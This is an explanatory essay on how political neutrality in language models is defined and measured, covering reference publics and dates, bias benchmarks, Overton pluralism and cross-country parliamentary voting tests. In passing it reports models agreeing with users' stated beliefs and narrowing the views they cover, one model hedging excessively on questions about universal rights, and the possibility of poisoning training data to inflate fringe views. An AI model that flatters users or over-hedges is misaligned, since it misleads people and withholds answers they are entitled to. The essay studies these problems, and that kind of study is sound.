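# Political neutrality in language models: balanced for which country, and for which year

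## What does it mean to call a language model politically neutral?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them political questions, like what a party stands for, whether a tax is fair, or how to argue against a ban. A politically neutral model is impartial, which Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* as not favouring some political viewpoints over others.

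That definition leaves out a baseline. An answer about abortion that is in the middle of the debate in one country may be at the edge of it in another, or may have been at the edge in the same country twenty years ago. Anyone who measures neutrality therefore has to choose a reference public and a reference date, whether or not they state them. The reference public is the population whose range of views the model should be balanced within, and the reference date is the date as of which those views are measured.

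### How a model comes to have political answers

A political slant can enter a language model at any stage of its development. In the sequence that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, developers first collect and filter a huge number of examples from across the internet. During pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the model makes predictions about this text, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, when those predictions are wrong. This produces a base model, which contains a great deal of information but has not been trained to behave as an assistant. In post-training, developers train the base model further on example answers and use people's ratings to make preferred kinds of answer more likely.

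In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the same unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with a prediction of disaster for the American people, and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The first continuation leans right and the second leans left. After post-training, the model described Medicare for All as a proposed reform, and called abortion a complex and sensitive topic before giving arguments for and against. In this model at least, the balanced manner that people associate with chatbots comes from post-training, and so from somebody's choices about which answers to prefer.

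A model's training data also ends at some date, called the training cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for the company's Claude Fable 5 model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the company released the model on June 9, 2026 and will not retire it before June 9, 2027, when its newest training text will be more than sixteen months old.

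Two further layers can sit between a model and its user. The first is the system prompt, text that a chatbot's operator places at the start of every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt in the Claude apps supplies up-to-date information and encourages factual, objective discussion, and the company revises it periodically. Those revisions do not reach customers who use the model through the API, the interface on which other firms build products. The second layer is web search, which fetches recent pages and gives their text to the model to use in its answer. Neither layer changes the model's weights, but both can vary, so the same model can give different political answers in different products. A claim of neutrality is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the product and its settings as well as the model.

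### Left, right and the political centre

The words left and right come from the French National Assembly of 1789, where supporters of the revolution sat on the left. Today the left-right axis combines economic and cultural questions. On economic matters, the left favours redistribution and a larger role for government, while the right favours markets. On cultural matters, such as sexual morality and immigration, the left is more permissive and the right more traditional or restrictive.

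In most publics, cultural and economic views are only loosely related. *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017) compared three cultural attitudes with two economic ones, using surveys taken in 99 nations between 1989 and 2014. Depending on the pair, people with right-wing cultural views tended to hold right-wing economic views in only 7 to 21 per cent of the nations. In 34 to 58 per cent, they tended to hold left-wing economic views, wanting protection in both domains. The average correlations were weak, from about −0.01 to −0.06, which suggests that a person's cultural views are a very poor guide to their economic ones, rather than that most of the world has a reversed axis. Americans who follow politics closely are an exception, which may be part of why a single axis seems natural in American discussions of bias.

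European parties' economic and cultural positions are also only loosely linked. Political scientists often add a second axis, GAL–TAN, which runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, nationalist and authoritarian. For *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe*, Rovny, Polk and colleagues (2025) asked 609 political scientists to place 279 parties. France's Rassemblement National, Spain's Vox and Germany's AfD are all radical right on cultural questions, but the experts placed the French party vaguely left of centre on economics and the other two on the right. By 2024, a party's economic position had effectively no correlation with its position on European integration.

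If a model's answers lean left on economics and equally far right on culture, a neutrality test with one axis will average the two and place the model in the center. The model may still be far from public opinion on both.

The political centre here means the midpoint of the reference public's views on one issue, while the Overton window is the range of political positions that a public treats as acceptable to discuss at a given time. The idea comes from Joseph Overton, a senior vice president at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s, according to the Mackinac Center (2025), he wanted to explain to potential donors how an organisation that contests no elections can still influence policy. He argued that politicians can safely back only the policies inside a "window" of what society accepts, and that research and persuasion can move the window. His colleague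 Joseph Lehman recalls that Overton drew the policies on a vertical line, from less free at the bottom to more free at the top, so that people would not confuse it with left and right. According to Lehman (2009), politicians mostly react to the window and only rarely shift it. Colleagues named the concept after Overton when he died in 2003. It originally covered policies that a politician could support without a backlash, and popular use broadened it to include what people may respectably say.

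Two language models can have similar default political positions but differ widely in their windows, the range of positions they will express. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, measured both by having models write essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with an economic axis and a social one. The models wrote first with no assigned role, which gave a default position, and then in eight extreme political roles, which showed how far each model would go. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, both since replaced by newer models, had defaults close to the centre, but GPT-4's window covered 45 per cent of the possible space and DeepSeek-R1's about 1 per cent.

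### Three things people mean by neutral

Some people judge a model's neutrality by the positions it takes when it has to choose. The usual test is a questionnaire that asks the model to agree or disagree with a list of statements, and a score near the middle counts as neutral. Tam points out that this format rules out balance from the start, since the model can't reply that there are good arguments on both sides. The score reflects forced choices, so it need not match what the same model writes when a user asks an open question, or how the model describes itself. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, reports that the models in effect class their own default stance as centrist, while their answers to the individual statements place them on the libertarian left. Random answers also average out to the centre, and the researchers expected,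 before testing, that middling scores from the smallest models would often reflect a weak response to the content of the statements.

Neutrality can also mean equal treatment. To test for it, researchers send a model two mirrored requests, one from each side of a dispute, and compare the replies for quality, tone and willingness to help. *Poli-Bias* (2026) does this for international conflicts, using pairs of scenarios that differ in the country concerned. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for one country but not the other in 22.3 and 14.2 per cent of the main pairs, while the other models did so in at most 2.8 per cent. Such a test doesn't require placing a model on a political scale, so a model with a perfectly centrist default could fail it, while one with a left-wing default could pass by writing equally good speeches for both sides.

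The remaining sense is perceived fairness, meaning whether people on each side find the answers fair. Testers measure it by showing answers to a panel and asking which way the answers lean. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) notes that what seems neutral to one person might seem biased to someone else, so it matters a great deal who is on the panel. Perceived fairness can also diverge from the other two properties. A model that declined every political request would treat both sides equally, but Fisher and colleagues note that users may see such restraint as censorship. They also cite evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their own views. If so, a model that agreed with each user might please both camps without being impartial in any useful sense.

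### The neutrality gap on one issue

The first of these meanings, a model's position, lends itself to a simple measure. Take one issue and one scale. Let *m* be the model's position on the scale and *c* the political centre of a public *P* at a date *t*. The neutrality gap is the difference:

gap(*P*, *t*) = *m* − *c*(*P*, *t*)

If higher numbers are further right, a positive gap means the model is to the right of that public's centre, a negative gap means it is to the left, and zero means the two coincide. The subtraction only makes sense if the model and the public have answered comparable questions on the same scale.

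Alongside their study, Malka and colleagues published the average score for each national survey on a scale that combines attitudes to abortion and homosexuality, from 0 (most left-wing) to 1 (most right-wing). As an illustration, a model might score exactly 0.5 on this scale.

| Public and date | Centre (*c*) | Gap if *m* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Andorra, 2005 | 0.271 | +0.229 |
| Albania, 1998 | 0.696 | −0.196 |
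| Albania, 2002 | 0.813 | −0.313 |
| Algeria, 2002 | 0.944 | −0.444 |

The same model, compared with each public in the table, is well to the right of Andorrans and to the left of Albanians. Even with *m* fixed, the gap differs between two Albanian surveys four years apart. No public in the table has its centre at 0.5, the middle of the questionnaire, though a test designer could easily take that value for the neutral answer.

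These surveys are old, so they aren't a reliable guide to opinion in those countries today. Their figures are also averages, which are only one way to find a midpoint. The median, the view of the person with half the public on either side, can be different. If half the public is at 0 and half is at 1, the average is 0.5, and a model with that score matches nobody's view.

A deeper objection to treating the centre as neutral comes from Fisher and colleagues, who argue that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, because moderate views are a political position like any other. A gap of zero does not answer this objection, since it shows only that a model sits at a particular public's midpoint, not whether it should. But the gap is a quantity, which suits their further claim, borrowed from the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality comes in degrees.

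### When a model takes no side

When asked an open question about abortion, most chatbots decline to choose or lay out several views instead of giving a number between 0 and 1. We still need something to use as *m*, and there are three places to look for it.

A reply's default framing is the terms in which it presents an issue before any argument begins. Fisher and colleagues give the case of a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools. A model may avoid the question by stating only that the current share is 30 per cent, but a reader may take this as an endorsement of that figure. They argue that even silence can favour one side, usually the stronger one.

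A reply that takes no side still depends on somebody's judgement about which views to include. Fisher and colleagues call presenting all reasonable viewpoints "reasonable pluralism", and they concede that people will dispute which viewpoints are reasonable. That dispute is about the Overton window, the range of views that a public considers discussable.

Neutrality also depends on how much space a reply gives each view. A crude measure is to give each view a position on the scale and average the positions, weighted by each view's share of the text. If 60 per cent of a reply argues for a position at 0.2 and 40 per cent argues for one at 0.8, then *m* = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, slightly left of the middle. But given equal space, two mild views at 0.4 and 0.6 have the same average, 0.5, as two extreme ones at 0.1 and 0.9, and word counts don't measure a sneering tone. Equal space can also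 be unfair, because it can make a poorly supported view look as credible as a well supported one.

A grader (a person or a second model that scores the answers) can assess framing, selection and space together. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a grader that compares each reply with two reference texts, one slanted left and one slanted right, and scores it from 1 to 5. A reply as slanted as the left-wing text gets a 1, one as slanted as the right-wing text gets a 5, and one balanced between them gets a 3. This gives an *m* for a model that never states an opinion, but the middle of the scale depends on the two texts. If both come from American politics, a 3 is midway between two American positions, which may be some distance from the centre in Albania or Andorra.

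## Whose views does each definition of balance depend on?

Most working definitions of balance depend on the views of a particular public, though this is often hard to spot. The dependence may come from the choice of topics, the wording of a prompt, or the people who rate the answers.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests for equal treatment, using 1,350 mirrored pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might concern Democratic healthcare policy and the other Republican healthcare policy. The prompts cover nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence.

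A grader, here Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates both replies on three measures. The main one is even-handedness, which means that both sides get similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores low. The second measure is how often replies acknowledge opposing perspectives, and the third is how often the model refuses.

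Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. The first four are too close together to rank. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and found that system prompts can appreciably affect even-handedness. The scores date from November 2025, and most of these models now have successors.

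Because a Claude model graded Claude models, Anthropic checked the results with other graders. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 per cent of even-handedness judgements and with Opus 4.1 on 94 per cent, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85 per cent. The appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes where the model graders differed on a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, or in which one side got the better argument. Claude failed those pairs. The graders' results differed most for Llama 4, the model with the lowest score.

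Agreement between graders suggests that they grade consistently, but it can't reveal a fault in the pairs themselves. A grader only compares the two replies it is given, so its scores won't show that the dispute has a third side, or that the public stopped arguing about it two years ago.

Anthropic acknowledges that its test covers mainly current American debate, does not assess other countries' politics, does not account for future changes, and counts every pair equally. Anthropic adds that an ideal test might weight topics by public opinion or some other measure of their importance. A weight based on how much the public cares about an issue is a salience weight. If *s* is a model's score on a topic and *w* is the topic's weight, the overall score is the sum of *w* × *s* over all topics, with the weights adding up to 1.

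The choice of weights can change a model's overall score a lot. Suppose a model scores 100 on 140 topics and 40 on the other ten. With equal weights, its overall score is (140 × 100 + 10 × 40) / 150 = 96. If topics are instead weighted by how much voters care about them, and those ten account for half the total, the same replies score 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. The ten topics might dominate one country's election but hardly come up in another's, or fade in the same country by the next election.

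### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach, grading single replies for signs of bias. The test has about 500 prompts: 100 topics, with five questions on each. The five questions range from a liberal, emotionally charged version through a neutral one to a conservative, charged version. GPT-5 thinking, the grader, looks for five faults:

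- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Among older models, o3 had a worst-case score of 0.138 and GPT-4o had one of 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. The models showed more bias in response to charged liberal prompts than to charged conservative ones.

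OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. This figure is easy to misread because, as OpenAI points out, most ChatGPT conversations are not about politics. If one reply in a thousand were political, 0.01 per cent of all replies would equal a tenth of the political replies.

OpenAI drew its topics from major US party platforms and from culturally prominent issues such as parenting and gender roles, so its reference public is clearly American. American parties normally adopt a platform in presidential election years, so the list is also tied to a date. The neutral point in each set of five questions also depends on someone's judgement. OpenAI classes a question about the biggest costs of an open US border with Mexico as conservative but neutral in tone, yet many Americans would dispute that the border is open.

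OpenAI began with American English, but says early results indicate that the main axes of bias are consistent across regions, and takes this to suggest that its framework generalises globally. It gives no regional scores. The claim is plausible for most of the five faults, because a reply that offers unprompted opinions or sneers at the user is at fault in any country. Coverage is an exception, because the grader has to know which views are legitimate to notice that one is missing, and those views vary by country. A reply that sets out the Democratic and Republican positions on health insurance may be complete in the United States. In a country whose parties all support public insurance and argue about waiting lists, the same reply would leave out what the parties disagree about. So the same kinds of bias may well appear everywhere, but a good score in one country isn't evidence of a good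 score in another.

### Can equal treatment do without a reference public?

A defender of paired prompts could reply that equal treatment needs no reference public. If a model writes equally good essays for and against a ban, it doesn't matter where the midpoint of public opinion is or how many people are on each side.

I think this reply is half right.

If support for the ban rises from 30 to 60 per cent, the neutrality gap changes for a model whose position stays fixed, but a comparison of the two essays gives the same result. A test of equal treatment is more robust than a test of positions because it doesn't require a political centre.

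Testing with paired prompts requires a list of disputes and the sides in each. Nobody writes a pair for and against a flat earth, because hardly anyone believes in one, but leaving that pair out still relies on a judgement about what some public believes. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that a model should represent significant views, meaning those that many people hold or that have consequences for many people. Both criteria depend on which population is counted.

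Test designers also choose how many sides to compare. A designer who applied the American pattern to France might pair a prompt that is left-wing on both economics and culture with one that is right-wing on both. That pair would leave out the Rassemblement National's mix of radical-right culture and vaguely left-of-centre economics. A model could treat both prompts equally well and still handle that party's supporters badly.

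Equal treatment also depends on wording. "Argue for gun control" has at least two possible opposites, "argue against gun control" and "argue for gun rights", and they call for different essays. Anthropic wants Claude to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones where possible, but a term that sounds neutral to one public can sound loaded to another, or to the same public ten years later. Equal treatment therefore works well when the number of people holding each view changes gradually, but badly when a new side appears, an old one splits, or the vocabulary changes.

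### Attention in proportion to acceptance

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave. On contested topics, the attention a view gets should follow its "level of acceptance" and the evidence for it, with exceptions for matters such as slavery and genocide. Unlike equal treatment, which can ignore how many people hold each view, this rule requires deciding whose acceptance counts, and at what time.

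A reply that divides its space in proportion to public opinion is guaranteed to match only the public whose proportions it uses. Suppose, leaving evidence aside, that two views sit at 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale. In country A, 70 per cent of people hold the first view and 30 per cent the second, so the average opinion is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. A reply that divides its space in the same proportions also has an average position of 0.38, so its neutrality gap in country A is zero by construction. In country B the shares are reversed and the average opinion is 0.62, so the same reply has a gap of 0.38 − 0.62 = −0.24.

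"Acceptance" could mean acceptance among the user's compatriots, all ChatGPT users, the world's adults or experts. The Model Spec's other provisions don't settle which. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a default that users and developers can override only with an explicit instruction, so that it doesn't drift in response to vague cues. The Model Spec also bars localisation from overriding defaults of this rank, except to comply with the law, so OpenAI could not otherwise make ChatGPT less objective in one country. But if acceptance is local, a model could follow the same rule everywhere and still give each view a different amount of space in Poland than in Portugal. If acceptance is global, both countries get the same reply, which may be out of proportion to opinion in both.

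The rule is also tied to a date, because OpenAI tries to write the Model Spec for the behaviour it wants up to three months ahead. Anyone at the company can propose a change, a group of staff from different departments approves the final text, and OpenAI uses public feedback in revisions. In one exercise, OpenAI compared people's judgements with the rankings of a model that applied the Model Spec. The two agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on the principle of objectivity, but disagreements clustered in certain areas, including political content, so people can evidently accept objectivity as a principle and still disagree about what an objective answer on politics looks like.

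*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of test scenarios that OpenAI now also uses to check its models against the document. Newer models comply better, though OpenAI notes that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by more recent policies. To test the rule on acceptance, whoever writes a scenario must first decide which views are widely accepted.

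### Equal approval from both sides

Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposed letting the people on each side judge. Under this definition, which he calls maximum equal approval, the best answer to a controversial question is the one that as many people as possible on each side find fair to their view, with the same percentage approving on both sides. People can approve of an answer they wouldn't have chosen, as long as they agree that it represents their view fairly among others.

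Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, state this formally. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two sides' approval scores for a reply. A reply is on the Pareto frontier if no other reply would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The maximum equal approval reply is the one on the frontier with the smallest difference between the scores:

*y*\* = the reply on the frontier that minimises |*s*₁ − *s*₂|

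If the frontier is continuous, and some replies on it please the first side more while others please the second side more, then there is a point where *s*₁ = *s*₂. There is only one such point, because if one reply scored 0.6 with both sides and another scored 0.7 with both, the first would be worse for both sides and so would not be on the frontier.

To test this, Stray and colleagues collected ten questions, mostly from Reddit posts, on each of 20 issues that divide Americans. Five models answered them in their default manner. GPT 5.4 also wrote a reply for each side and a balanced reply, which had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Each of the 7,434 participants, all in the United States, stated their positions on four issues and rated one reply per issue without knowing which model had written it.

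| Reply | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Share of issues where it is on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% |

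Grok's default replies show why the definition has two parts. The two sides liked them almost equally, but on 19 of the 20 issues another reply would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. The balanced reply came out best on 12 issues. On average, each side's approval of it was less than 10 per cent lower than for a reply that simply argued that side's case, though on abortion conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about school vouchers, rejecting the whole exercise.

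Maximum equal approval has the advantage of not relying on a single left-right axis. Even in this American sample, views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main liberal-conservative divide. In principle, the method would work in any country if it used local issues and raters.

Its reference date is harder to pin down, because the ingredients come from different years. The ratings are recent. The two main collections of Reddit posts date from 2019 and 2021. To define the sides, Stray and colleagues chose one standard question per issue, mostly from past opinion polls. For gun control they had three candidates:

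- whether to protect gun rights or control gun violence, in nine surveys from 2013 to 2022
- whether to favour stricter gun laws, in 14 surveys from 1999 to 2013
- whether to protect the right to own guns or control gun ownership, in 39 surveys from 1993 to 2024

They based their question on the last, because it gave the most distinct positions and pollsters had asked it so often and for so long. That makes sense if the aim is a stable question, but it favours the older form of a dispute. Their standard question on abortion is whether it should be legal, while a related Pew question from 2026 concerns abortion pills. The affirmative action question comes from polls taken between 1995 and 2000, and the police funding question comes from a 2020 poll. Participants gave current answers to questions that earlier pollsters had thought worth asking.

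Stray and colleagues concede that people may disagree about who counts as a side. They suggest a rule from the theory of fair representation, which guarantees representation to any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people, where *n* is the population and *k* is the number of positions there is room for. With room for four positions, the threshold is a quarter of the population, so a view with 30 per cent support in one country and 10 per cent in another would be guaranteed a place only in the first. Once a side is included, its size doesn't affect which reply has maximum equal approval. If opinion moves from an even split to 80–20, that reply can stay the same, provided each side still finds the same things fair, while a proportional reply has to change.

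Any rule that counts supporters can also be manipulated. Stray warns that an adversary could plant text in a model's training data to make a fringe position look popular.

### Covering the range of acceptable views

Balance can also be defined by the range of views a model will express or present. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi had models write essays in extreme political roles and found that their ranges covered from 0.3 to 67.5 per cent of the Political Compass. Only seven of the 27 models covered more than half. Newer models tended to have wider ranges, but their default positions were further left and more libertarian.

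However, the percentages are shares of the questionnaire's whole square, which includes positions that are unacceptable in every country. A model with a window of 100 per cent would write in favour of even those positions. A bigger window makes a model more permissive, but whether it also makes the model more balanced depends on what a particular public finds acceptable. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi call their audit a snapshot because acceptable opinion changes.

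Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, started from people. Overton pluralism means that a reply includes all the reasonable answers to a question, where an answer can qualify as reasonable if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Their measure for a single question is:

coverage = viewpoints represented in the reply / viewpoints in the window

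About 1,200 Americans, representative by age, gender, ethnicity and party, wrote down their own views and voted on one another's statements. The researchers grouped people with similar votes and counted each group as a viewpoint. The participants also rated how well eight models' replies represented them, from 1 to 5. A viewpoint counted as covered if its group's average rating was at least 4. A model's score is its average coverage over all questions.

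There were six viewpoints on gun control. About 61 per cent of the public wanted stricter laws, and about 5 per cent held a mixed position. A reply that covered only these two viewpoints would score 2/6, or 0.33, if all six counted equally, and about 0.66 if each were weighted by its share of the public. The unweighted score treats a small minority like a majority, as maximum equal approval does, while the weighted score is closer to OpenAI's rule on acceptance.

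The eight models' scores were low, from 0.35 to 0.41 across 60 questions. Coverage reached only 0.69 even when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the models represented it. Replies that Americans rated as less slanted also tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a moderate correlation of −0.41, so a bland reply may avoid offending either party but still omit many people's views.

Although 45 of the 60 questions came from an international group of contributors, Americans supplied all the viewpoints. The reference date is also fixed. Because new surveys are expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested an automated version, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts how the original participants would rate a new reply. Its ranking of models correlated well with the human ranking, at 0.88. This version can score a model released years later, but only against the views of the original participants.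 The researchers call for benchmarks that keep up with shifts in the Overton window.

Researchers have barely studied how Overton windows differ between countries. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and argue that any claim of pluralism has to state whose preferences define success. Four of the works measured Overton pluralism against a clearly defined population, but none of them compared countries or regions. Naming a country may not be enough. In their hypothetical example, 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of an equally large group prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the national average of 50 per cent.

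Coverage can also vary with the user. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, models covered fewer of the views in real online discussions after the user revealed a belief. If a model tends to agree with people, a score based on questions that reveal nothing about the user may therefore overstate how many views it covers for users who share their beliefs.

### Neutrality by approximation

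Fisher and colleagues object to full neutrality on philosophical grounds. They also point out that the people who select the training data and rate the answers have views, and that a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased reply. They propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality in a single reply, a whole system or the whole market. Almost all of them still require a judgement that depends on which public is in question.

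| Technique | What it involves | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Which questions are too political |
| Avoidance | Giving related facts without answering | Which facts would sound like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Labelling a slanted reply as slanted | What counts as slanted |
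| Uniform neutrality | Answering alike whoever and wherever the user is | Which public the common answer should suit |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirroring the user's own slant | Nothing beyond the user's own views |
| System transparency | Publishing a system's overall biases | The baseline for measuring them |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different slants | How wide a range they should span |

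Reflective neutrality avoids the problem by using a single person as the reference public. However, Fisher and colleagues note that it may reinforce people's biases and reduce their exposure to opposing views. Uniform neutrality instead gives everybody the same answer, so the neutrality gap varies from public to public.

Fisher and colleagues also examined which techniques models were using, with a set of mostly American questions. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21 per cent of its replies. All the models they tested are now old, but their treatment of universal rights is of more lasting interest. They based their questions about these rights on the United Nations declaration of 1948 and decided that models should answer them directly, without balancing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nonetheless gave several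 views on 68.8 per cent of them, which the researchers regarded as excessive caution. Many readers will agree, but that judgement depends on first deciding that these questions are settled, and publics differ over which questions are settled.

Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" instead of a single score. The label would break a system's biases down by type, such as economic and social, and describe where they might come from. They want separate labels for different countries and languages. Each label would also need a date, because a new version of the model or a change in public opinion could make it wrong.

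## Can one model be balanced in every country?

Fisher and colleagues want separate bias labels for different countries, which makes sense only if a model's bias differs between countries. Researchers have begun to check this by testing the same models on the politics of several countries.

### The same models in three parliaments

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) had models vote on real motions from three parliaments: 2,701 Dutch motions from 2022 to 2024, 10,584 Norwegian ones from 2018 to 2024, and 2,480 Spanish ones from 2016 to 2025. The study kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preambles often contain persuasive language. The models were told to answer "for" or "against", and in Spain they could also abstain. The study tested eight general models, including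 GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, and added a Norwegian model in Norway and a Spanish one in Spain. All of them are old or small by the standards of late 2026.

Votes show which parties a model agrees with, but they don't give it a position on a political map. For that, Chen and colleagues used the parties' economic and GAL–TAN scores from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. The projection works like this:

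1. Write each party's votes as a row of numbers, with 1 for a vote in favour, −1 for a vote against and, in Spain, 0 for an abstention. Together the rows form a table, *X*.
2. Find a function *f* that predicts the parties' expert scores, *Y*, from their votes, so that *f*(*X*) ≈ *Y*.
3. Apply *f* to a model's votes. The result estimates the scores that experts would give a party with the same voting record.

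Because there are thousands of motions and at most 15 parties, an ordinary regression could fit the parties perfectly in infinitely many ways. Chen and colleagues instead used partial least squares, which condenses the votes into a few combinations chosen because they vary together with the expert scores. A motion that divides left from right has a lot of influence, and one that every party supports has none. As a check, they left out one party at a time and predicted its scores from the others. The votes accounted for roughly 81 to 97 per cent of the variation in the expert scores.

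| Parliament | Nearest parties on the map | Highest voting agreement | Lowest voting agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | On economics, D66, GroenLinks-PvdA and Volt; on culture, DENK, ChristenUnie and CDA | SP, PvdD, GroenLinks-PvdA, DENK | PVV, FvD |
| Norway | Labour, Socialist Left, Red, Greens | Red, Socialist Left, Greens | Conservatives, Progress Party |
| Spain | PSOE, ERC, Junts | Left-wing parties | PP, Vox |

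In all three countries the models voted most like left-wing parties and least like right-wing ones, but their positions on the map varied more between countries. In the Netherlands they scored about 4 to 6 out of 10 on economics, in the same range as the progressive and centre-left parties. On GAL–TAN, where higher scores are more traditional, they scored about 5 to 6, while those parties scored 1 to 2. In Norway the models were slightly further left and less traditional, close to the core of the progressive bloc. In Spain they were a little further right on economics, and closest to the Socialists (PSOE) and two Catalan nationalist parties.

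Chen and colleagues conclude that models hold liberal-progressive cultural positions across all three countries. That conclusion fits the Norwegian results better than the Dutch ones, where the map and the voting agreement differ on culture. One possible reason is that models may vote less consistently than parties do. A model that supports some motions from each camp can end up in the middle of the map without holding a moderate view on anything. Agreement scores can also mislead, because a model that tends to say yes will agree most with whichever parties vote for the most motions. The exact distances on the map deserve little weight because there were so few parties to fit the function. The overall left-right pattern is more reliable, and it held under several rewordings of the prompt in the Dutch and Norwegian tests.

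The researchers also attributed each motion to different parties while leaving its text unchanged. For each party they calculated an index:

index = 100 × (share of motions supported with the party's name − share supported with no name)

If a model supports 60 per cent of motions with no name attached and 54 per cent of the same motions when they carry Vox's name, the index for Vox is −6. Right-wing parties had the most consistently negative scores in all three countries, especially with GPT-4o mini. Some models treated one country's parties differently from another's. Mistral 7B showed a strong negative bias towards nearly all the Norwegian parties but little towards Dutch or Spanish ones, and DeepSeek 7B showed a strong negative bias towards almost all the Spanish parties.

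National models did not solve the problem. The Norwegian and Spanish models leaned the same way as the general ones, and neither aligned especially closely with its own country's parties.

These results don't give a neutrality gap in the strict sense, because they use the positions of parties, not the public's. Each party gets one point on the map, whatever its share of the vote. The reference periods also differ, since the Dutch motions span about two years and the Spanish ones about nine.

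### Government and opposition instead of left and right

The benchmark in *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's attitude to each country's government with its attitude to the opposition, rather than using a left-right axis. It uses posts on X by about 200 politicians in 23 countries. The researchers discarded reposts, greetings and uncontroversial posts, grouped the rest by similarity, and kept 100 varied posts for each side in each country, or 4,600 in total.

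Each model responded to every post in seven ways. Five were multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model agreed with the post or supported it. The other two were a written reply to the post and a comment to share it with, which a second model classified as support, opposition, neutrality or uncertainty. A stance counted only if it was reasonably consistent across these formats, and often it wasn't. In a check of 2,000 cases with one Gemma 3 model, at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed 73 per cent of the time. The reply and the comment both matched them in only about half of those cases.

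Osman and colleagues report results for the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Palestine. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 4 per cent of posts from Russia's ruling bloc and opposed 17 per cent. It consistently supported 42 per cent of the Russian opposition's posts and opposed 2 per cent. Most models also favoured the American opposition, the Democrats, over the ruling Republicans. But in Ukraine and Palestine, every model expressed support for both sides, so the models did not favour oppositions over governments in every country. DictaLM, an Israeli model, never opposed any group's posts, which probably reflects a tendency to agree rather than a political view.

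Replacing left and right with government and opposition makes the test usable in countries where the older labels fit badly, but it makes the result depend heavily on the date. The posts go back to January 2023, when Joe Biden was president, but the benchmark counts the Democrats as the opposition. A 2023 post in which a Democrat defended the Biden administration would therefore count as an opposition post. After a change of government, a model could go from favouring the opposition to favouring the government without changing its answers.

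Equal support for both sides isn't an obvious target either. A model that endorsed posts by the Russian government and its opponents at the same rate might seem balanced to some Russians, but most Ukrainians would probably disagree.

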